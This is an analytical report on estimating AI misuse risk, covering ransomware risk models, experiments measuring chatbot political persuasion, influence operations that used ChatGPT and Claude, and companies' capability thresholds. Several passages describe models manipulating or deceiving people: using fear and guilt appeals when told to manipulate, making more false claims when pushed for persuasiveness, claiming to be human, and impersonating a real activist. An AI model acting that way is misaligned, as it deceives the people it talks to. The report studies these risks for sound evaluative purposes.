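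I think the human study supports Fabien more than SaferAI on this point. Splitting up the question led the experts to fairly similar probability estimates, but they still disagreed widely about how many groups would attack and how much damage those groups would do. Those quantities are nearly as hard to estimate as the total.

Asking experts directly for total damage also has a weakness. GovAI reports that experts in the survey on computer worms estimated the total but disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. Estimating each factor separately could have helped, because a policy that keeps out new attackers may do little about experienced ones.

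SaferAI bases its case for publishing rough numbers on the history of nuclear safety. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the chance of a serious reactor accident. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the commission itself rejected some of its findings. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that same year began with much the same kind of minor failure.

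The nuclear comparison is limited because criminals, unlike valves, respond to profit. But it does support publishing the working behind an estimate. A reader of the ransomware baseline can see that one choice between 40% and 90% doubles the answer, and can dispute that choice. False precision is therefore mainly a danger for people who see only the total. A rating of "moderate risk" would have rested on similar assumptions that readers couldn't see.

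### Checking the estimates against real attacks

When SaferAI published its summary, it had not yet compared its risk models with data on real incidents. Murray and colleagues propose two ways to test them. Researchers could predict the results of uplift experiments before anyone runs them, or compare the risk models' predictions with security companies' records. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can do every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track ransomware groups to notice.

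Such an increase would show up only in records that separate this kind of attack from the rest. One source the researchers cite reports about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, or 10,000 a year at that rate. The 128 successes in the baseline would be about 1% of those, so even tripling them would barely change the overall count.

A visible rise would also be hard to attribute, because AI models keep improving while criminals and police change their behaviour. The absence of a rise might be more informative. If AI can do every task in the benchmark and the number of attacks per group stays flat, either the experts expected too much or something the risk model leaves out, such as safeguards or better defences, is limiting attackers. SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where there are far fewer attacks to check the estimates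 against.

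## Political persuasion experiments and the step to votes

Persuasion has better evidence than biology at both ends of the chain from capability to harm. Researchers can test whether a model changes people's minds by experimenting on real people, with little risk of harm. Elections are also frequent, and political scientists have spent decades measuring how often campaigns change votes, whereas there is no long record of AI-enabled epidemics to check estimates against. The hard part is connecting the experimental results to votes.

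A model can change an election result only if its message changes enough votes, in the right places, to overturn the winning margin. Each of those voters has to see the message, pay attention to it, change their view, keep the new view until election day and vote on it. Most experiments measure the change of view, and they pay participants to see the message and engage with it. Intent is less uncertain than in biology, because every campaign wants votes. Persuading voters is usually legal, so whether it counts as misuse depends on who does it and how honestly.

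### Changing opinions in a nine-minute chat

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 AI models that argued for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

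The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. These are points on the opinion scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A ten-point average could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people reversed their opinion, which would affect an election very differently.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing. Two versions of GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore wouldn't keep this ability from a group with modest resources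 and some technical skill.

The uplift depends on what a campaign could do without AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chats with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 to videos of people arguing for the same policies, including real campaign advertisements. Their roughly 10,400 participants also came from Prolific. The chats and videos were about equally persuasive, so a campaign that could already make good advertisements would have gained little from the chats per person reached.

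That result soon went out of date. In August 2025, three of the same researchers tested four newer models on 12,988 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 14 points and the video's about 6, though the video figure came from an earlier experiment because a technical fault had left the new video blank. A chat takes more of a voter's time than a video of a minute or less, which may explain part of the advantage. The models agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

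The newest models in these experiments were also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against crowd workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more.

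The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage may be much smaller in speech, because a canvasser talking at an ordinary 150 words a minute could say nearly 240 words in the time a debater took to type 54.

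### Real candidates

Most of these experiments concerned policies, on which many people have no firm opinion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested candidate preferences, which are closer to votes. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, models arguing for the opposing candidate moved both Harris and Trump voters towards that candidate.

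These experiments are good evidence that a conversation with an AI can affect opinions, even about famous candidates in a bitter campaign. They are weaker evidence about votes, because they measured what people said they preferred and intended to do. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this might have made them more resistant, but they had also agreed to listen, which most voters haven't.

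### Many facts, some of them false

In the 2025 British experiments, models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, 27% more so than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. They used a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

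Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also predicted which combination of model, training and instructions would be most persuasive. About 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. Telling one model to make up information led it to make slightly more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author of both this study and the election experiments, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that makes many claims quickly may run out of well-supported ones.

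The false claims didn't make people much more suspicious either. In the trial against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had made things up. A dishonest campaign would therefore gain little from lying and also risk little. Making models more truthful would be worthwhile for its own sake, but they would probably keep most of their persuasive power.

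The instruction to use facts also works better with some models than others. When Chen and colleagues gave it to GPT-4.1, the model's persuasive effect fell from 17 points to 13. A safety test that uses only one set of instructions could therefore run into the elicitation problem and understate what a model can do.

### Signing a petition and giving money

A changed opinion matters to an election only if someone acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults, in another paid survey, to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the first experiment, people who spent about seven minutes talking with a model that argued for the petition were 12.8 percentage points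 more likely to sign than a control group who talked to a model about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. This is weak evidence that the effects are unrelated, because with only 15 points the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. More convincing evidence is that the instruction to use facts was the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures.

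Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. A campaign could therefore gain from AI by getting its own supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind. Each such voter adds one vote to the margin, while a voter who switches between two candidates changes it by two. But signing a petition takes a minute or two on a website that is already open, so the experiment probably overstates how easily a chat would get somebody to a polling station.

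Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for harmful manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through sites that pay for online tasks. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model for at least five exchanges. The comparison group read cards that argued for the same choice just as one-sidedly, which makes this a fairer test of uplift than comparing the model with no persuasion.

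These are the policy results. "Told to manipulate" means the model had instructions to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone.

| | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
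| Agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The gap between the model and the cards was much smaller for actions than for opinions, and the difference in donations was not statistically significant. The actions were also less real than those in the British petition study, because the charities were invented and participants only had to say they would sign or give.

Telling the model to manipulate people made little difference to the results, although an automated grader found manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies with those instructions and 9% without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were, if anything, associated with less persuasion. A test that only counts manipulative language would therefore be a poor measure of how many people a model can influence. Results also varied a lot by subject. The model had its largest effects on opinions about investments, but on health it sometimes did worse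 than the cards.

### What is left after a month, and after ten

Elections rarely take place nine minutes after a conversation. Several researchers contacted participants again later, and much of the effect had gone.

| What people discussed | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| British policies, with GPT-4o in 2024–25 | Opinion shifted on a 0–100 scale | 36% to 42% of the shift left after a month |
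| US immigration policy, with Claude 3.5 | About 13% more people in favour | About 5% more after five weeks |
| British policies, with 2025–26 models | 12.9 points on a 0–100 scale | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Donating to Save the Children, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 more pence given out of £1 | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |

Roughly a third of the effect in the election experiments lasted more than a month, according to a summary of Lin and colleagues' work. The rows use different models, issues and measures, so they can't be combined into one curve, but they suggest that more than half of a conversation's effect fades in the first month and most of the rest within a year.

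Effects produced by people faded too. In the trial against experts, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead months later, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Someone who read only the initial results would greatly overestimate how much one conversation in January affects a vote in November. But any effect after ten months is some evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

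In the donation experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. But people were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus they had just received. When they got another £1 months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

### The price of a voter's attention

Chen and colleagues built their framework around the stages that paid experiments skip. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they split persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. They estimated the cost of the first step by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They divided the cost of each conversation by its lasting effect, which they took to be the 5-point increase in support that remained after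 five weeks.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

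The chatbot looks cheaper than the video, and the cost range was almost the same when a journal published the paper in 2026, at $48 to $75 (Hedrih, 2026, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*). But this result depends on the researchers' assumption that the video would have 1% of its experimental effect in the real world and the chat would have all of it.

The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would make the video's lasting effect 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. If the chat also kept only 14% of its experimental effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The chat may warrant a smaller discount, because people who answer an advertisement have chosen to talk. But the researchers found that people who came through Meta engaged less than the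 paid participants, and they acknowledge that the chat's real effect may be smaller than they assumed.

The cheaper Meta figure also counts anyone who wrote even one message as having had a full conversation. Only 73 of the 102 people who responded to that advertisement wrote a second message. Counting just those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result. The 5 points are the increase in support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. Many of the people persuaded may still have voted for the same candidate as before, so changing an actual vote probably costs much more, with either the chat or the video.

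Reaching enough people is the larger obstacle. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and fewer than 1 in 100 wrote two messages. Showing it to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would persuade an estimated 57,000 people, or 0.044% of those who saw it. That is slightly less than the 0.05% assumed for the video. Under the researchers' assumptions, the chatbot's hundredfold advantage in persuasiveness over the video disappears because so few people choose to talk to it.

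Better models help a campaign persuade the people who respond, but not get more people to respond. If the 2025 models' lead over the immigration video lasted, it would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about a third, to between $32 and $49. A campaign that got 3% of people to respond instead of 1% would triple the number it persuaded. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who worked on all three Hackenburg studies, makes this argument about digital content in general. He argues that exposure is often the bottleneck because the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its effect on each person.

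### What ordinary campaigns achieve

The base rate for political persuasion comes from field experiments, in which real campaigns contact a random selection of voters during an election and researchers compare them with voters the campaign left alone. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments from American elections and added nine of their own. The average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero in both sets.

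This differs sharply from the laboratory results, and better arguments alone may not remove the difference, because by the time of a general election most voters know which party they prefer and have heard from both sides. But these experiments tested contacts such as doorstep visits, phone calls and letters, so they don't show what a long conversation with a 2026 model would do.

Experiments that find an average effect of zero can also miss small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 percentage points in an evenly divided electorate, an experimenter would need about a million voters in each group, unless they had other information about how those voters would behave. Some elections are decided by less than 0.2 points. The field experiments are therefore strong evidence that campaign contact does not routinely move many voters, but weak evidence about whether it could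 decide a very close race.

According to PoliSciData's summary, Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact could change votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect tended to fade. The AI experiments look a lot like the second exception, since they mostly take place outside the last days of a campaign and measure opinions immediately.

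The first exception suggests a different use for AI. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to learn which voters it could persuade. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. If AI made such experiments cheap enough for every campaign, it could change more votes by helping campaigns choose whom to persuade than by making better arguments. None of the chatbot experiments measures the effect of choosing voters this way.

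### Which way the laboratory errs

The biggest reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory is probably that participants in these experiments are paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about their own petition results, and suspect that getting people to engage matters more than the model's rhetorical strategy. Survey volunteers may also be more open to discussion than the average voter, and a voter who distrusts chatbots can close the window. But labelling the chatbot as an AI doesn't seem to put people off. In the immigration experiment, Claude was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

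The experiments also have no opposing campaign. Druckman lists competition and time among the settings researchers need to consider in his framework for research on persuasion. If two parties had equally good chatbots and each persuaded 10,000 of the other's voters, the margin would stay the same, even though an experiment on either chatbot would show a large effect. The risk to an election therefore comes mainly from unequal access. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the models could create this imbalance by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

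Other features of the experiments could make the measured effects smaller than they would be in everyday use. Participants usually had one conversation on a subject, with a chatbot they had no history with. Nobody has shown whether weekly conversations would keep the effect from fading or whether people would stop listening. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might have some of the influence of a friend, and political messages from friends can be unusually effective.

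In the 2025 British experiments, models that knew a participant's existing opinion and nine facts such as age and party were only 0.4 points more persuasive, and no method of personalising the argument added more than a point. This is good evidence against the popular fear that a few demographic details make a model much more persuasive. It is much weaker evidence about a model with access to years of private messages, which might learn what a person is worried about and when they are likely to listen.

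The age of the models matters more, because the cost estimates use models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have already outperformed the advertisements that those models only matched. The trial against experts ended in May 2026, so it also leaves out the strongest models now available. Better arguments may bring diminishing returns, because people can read only so much and some will never change their minds, but it is not yet clear where the limit is.

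Exposure could also become much cheaper. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Whoever controlled such a chatbot would not need to buy advertisements or pay anyone to listen. To use invented numbers, if a chatbot had 60 million adult users in the United States and changed the views of one in a thousand, that would be 60,000 people, slightly more than the estimate for showing the Meta advertisement to half the country's adults. Very few people could do this, mainly the developer, its staff or someone who had broken into its systems. But the average effect per user would be a fiftieth of the one in the cost estimates, so an outside researcher would need about four million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

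## Influence operations and the audience they reach

In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to read a chatbot's arguments, but a real campaign has to find its own audience. The best public evidence of how well AI-assisted campaigns do this comes from influence operations, in which people try to sway opinion or politics while hiding who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic look for such operations among their users, ban the accounts and publish some of what they find. Their reports document real attempts to manipulate the public, but seldom show whether those attempts changed anyone's mind.

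### What two operations used ChatGPT for

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one campaign run from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators, who targeted Latin America, used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also appeared to control a supposed research centre whose local staff did not seem to know who employed them. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), AI-generated fake material was a minority of the workload.

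Some of the operation's false claims nevertheless spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

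The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

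The same people used the same AI tool for both, so the difference probably has a lot to do with how the content was distributed. An outlet already has readers, while a new fake account has to attract them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays a similar pattern from the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

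The count of articles overstates how many editors the Iranians fooled. Some pieces appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without staff review. Not all of an outlet's followers read each article, and according to Johnson, the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

### Six grades of reach

Both companies grade operations on a scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020). The grade depends on where the content travels and who repeats it.

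| Category | How far the content spreads | Example from the companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Batches of tweets about Kenyan politics |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The Iranian operators' comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fabricated news videos in Bangladesh |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | The Iranian operators' articles |
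| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | The Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Investigators can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, because it requires only evidence that is visible from outside. Brookings describes this as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, so a high grade is not evidence that the operation persuaded anyone.

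A single person's reaction can determine an influence operation's grade. The Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. According to NPR, OpenAI considered this its widest-reaching case so far because a political figure had responded in public.

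If the forged email caused the school event, the operation arguably belongs in Category 6, because the event was a concrete action. But the evidence for this is largely the operators' own report, and OpenAI found that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

An official denial is also ambiguous evidence of how many people a claim reached. It shows that officials thought the claim was worth answering, but they might answer a little-known rumour about the water supply because panic would be harmful. The denial may then reach more people than the rumour did and leave most of them better informed.

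### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes nine influence cases and grades eight of them. It places one in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4.

The case with the most published articles had little reach. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. The agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic placed the operation in Category 2.

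The operations with the widest genuine audiences reached them through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material that a local radio station broadcast every day. These broadcasts earned the operation a Category 4 grade. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017. Airing propaganda on a station set up for that purpose is a much smaller achievement than getting it past an independent editor, but both can receive the same grade.

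Anthropic did not grade the four people who used Claude to prepare material for Russian state outlets. One post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views on Telegram, and other text was broadcast. These outlets already had editors and audiences, so Claude mainly let each employee produce more. Much of the audience would presumably have received similar propaganda without Claude.

Many of the operators also used Claude for management. They had it write doctrine manuals and employment contracts, and compile databases of people to target. The operator in the Central African Republic used it to score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. A count of AI-written posts would miss this help, which could matter a lot to a small group that can't afford to hire planners.

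### Articles, views and changed minds

In a hypothetical example, one campaign publishes 9,000 articles with 20 readers each, and another publishes 100 articles with 5,000 readers each. The first has 90 times the output, but the second has more readers, 500,000 against 180,000. All of the first campaign's readers are undecided, while four-fifths of the second's already agree with it and the rest are undecided. If each campaign persuades one in a thousand of its undecided readers, the first persuades 180 people and the second persuades only 100, despite having more readers.

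Views can also be fake. One of Anthropic's cases involved a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics that used about a thousand fake accounts. Its operators could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Their dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for another official, but Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and a client who paid for them might not have reached any real people.

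SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that a rigorous assessment of influence has to measure a change in behaviour against what would probably have happened otherwise. Shares and views are useful only as steps towards that estimate. This is the right standard, but investigators who discover an operation after it has started rarely have a comparison group. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no sign that campaigns from China about American data centres had shifted opinion or reached a wider public. Their limited reach makes a large effect unlikely, but investigators could easily miss a small one.

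### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns also use AI openly, in advertisements whose sponsors voters can usually identify. By June, AI-made clips and images were widespread in advertisements for the November midterms, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly. Spending on all political advertising was close to $2 billion by late May, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

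Spending measures how much exposure campaigns bought. It doesn't show how many votes the advertisements changed, or how much AI contributed to any change. If a campaign would have spent the same money on filmed advertisements, AI's contribution is only the difference in effect between the AI and filmed versions, plus whatever the campaign saved on filming. An artificial sunset behind a candidate probably works about as well as a real one. The attack ads Axios describes, which put opponents in fictitious situations, could have a different effect because viewers may believe them.

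FiftyPlusOne points to growing evidence that AI-generated advertisements may also backfire on their sponsors, because Americans distrust AI. Backfiring seems more likely when viewers know that AI made the advertisement, but Axios reports that campaigns disclosed this voluntarily, if at all.

Election results can't easily show whether campaign advertisements made with AI affect votes. Campaigns choose whether to use AI, and those that do may differ from the rest in money, party or how close the race is. Comparing races with and without these advertisements would mix their effect with those differences. A better test would be to show the AI version of an advertisement in randomly chosen areas and a conventional version in others.

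### Which operations get caught

The Russian operators in Latin America exposed themselves partly by using ChatGPT for office work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that they wanted a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". A more careful group would write its reports elsewhere, so the known cases, like the banned hacking accounts, probably overrepresent careless operators.

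AI may make this bias worse. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that investigators used to recognise networks of fake accounts by their repetitive behaviour, and that AI has made this harder. But operators benefit only if they use AI carefully. The French agency's sites were exposed because they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

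Anthropic also sees operations while they are still producing content, and it banned several before they could build an audience, so their low reach is weak evidence that they would have failed. Lack of time doesn't explain every case of low reach, though. The Iranian operators' articles appeared over about fifteen months, and the comments in the same campaign still attracted little attention.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly use several companies' models, so one company may see only part of a campaign. In Bangladesh, a man who made fake news with Claude also used it to write 1,500 image prompts, which he probably entered into another company's model. Anthropic found its Kenyan case through a tip from OpenAI. The two companies also linked operations on different continents to the same Russian organisation, Politology, so adding up their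 cases would count the same group more than once.

A refusal may stop one request while having little effect on the wider campaign. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user also used it to edit status reports that revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI called that effort "resource-intensive", which suggests most of its capacity lay outside the chatbot.

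### Whether writing was ever the obstacle

In 2024 Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, said that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). If a campaign spends a tenth of its budget on producing content and the rest on getting people to see it, free content lets it buy only 11% more exposure. Many operators could already copy content, which was cheaper than using AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined on a supposed institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site, and their typical posts still got few views.

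The French agency's 8,913 articles also support Nimmo's view, but the Iranian articles fit it less well. Linvill told NPR that AI helped the operators write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish their articles, which he thought would have been much harder a few years ago. If he is right, better writing removed an obstacle to distribution, because editors controlled access to readers. Production and distribution are separate problems when a campaign buys advertisements, but much less so when someone has to like the content before passing it on.

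Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, who thinks AI has also made delivery faster and larger in scale. Conversation is the most plausible way to do this, because a model can hold thousands of conversations at once and adapt each one, while a person can manage only a few. But strangers still have to answer, and in the experiment that advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, fewer than one in a hundred sent more than one message.

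In one of Anthropic's cases, operators linked to an Iranian opposition group got around that obstacle by having Claude imitate a real activist in live political conversations with his contacts. The contacts apparently didn't know that AI was involved, and they had a reason to reply because they thought they knew the sender. This approach is hard to scale because each impersonation reaches only one person's acquaintances. Anthropic doesn't report whether the conversations changed anyone's views.

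Anthropic placed that operation in Category 2, the same grade as the French agency's neglected websites. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that Nimmo's scale works well for campaigns that seek to go viral but poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. A private conversation with a trusted friend may be far more persuasive than a public post, but the scale doesn't account for that. If operators move towards such conversations, they could gain influence without receiving higher grades.

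Influence operations could also spread their claims through chatbots they don't control. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports on a network of fake local news sites across 14 American states that researchers believe was built to make chatbots favour certain candidates. If chatbots use such sites when voters ask about a local race, publishing thousands of cheap articles could be an effective way to reach people, even if hardly anyone visits the sites. The network is evidence that somebody is trying this, but it doesn't show that chatbots repeated its claims or that voters believed them.

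## What company frameworks and government rules ask to be shown

When AI companies decide how to release a model, they know a good deal about what it can do but very little about who will misuse it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for these decisions, with capability thresholds for the dangers they consider most serious. The frameworks are voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

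### Where each threshold stops

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and was still in use in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The table covers the thresholds for deliberate misuse in all three frameworks and gives Google's in the wording it adopted in September 2025.

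| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creates a known threat |
| Biology: OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model unaided | None stated | Creates a highly dangerous threat |
| Biology: Anthropic, known weapons | People with, say, a science degree | None stated | Makes or obtains a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploys it |
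| Biology: Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Designs and deploys a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
| Biology: Google | Actors with low to medium resources | None stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | None stated | Existing bottlenecks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of flaws |
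| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | None needed beyond someone to set a goal | None stated | Exploits new flaws in many hardened critical systems, or attacks hardened targets in new ways |
| Cyber: Google | None stated | None stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Persuasion: Google | None stated | None stated | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm |

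Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has one for persuasion.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes, covers only creating the threat. If novices could make a known virus with a model's help but did not know how to release it, the model would still cross the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also covers the next stage, deployment, so the same finding would be evidence that the model had not crossed it.

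OpenAI requires "meaningful" help and Anthropic requires a model to "significantly help", but neither company specifies how much help is enough or attaches a success rate. The 2025 laboratory trial is relevant to the creation stage, but readers can't tell from either framework what result in that trial would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. This is a reasonable way to avoid relying on an outdated test, but it makes its threshold decisions harder for outsiders to check.

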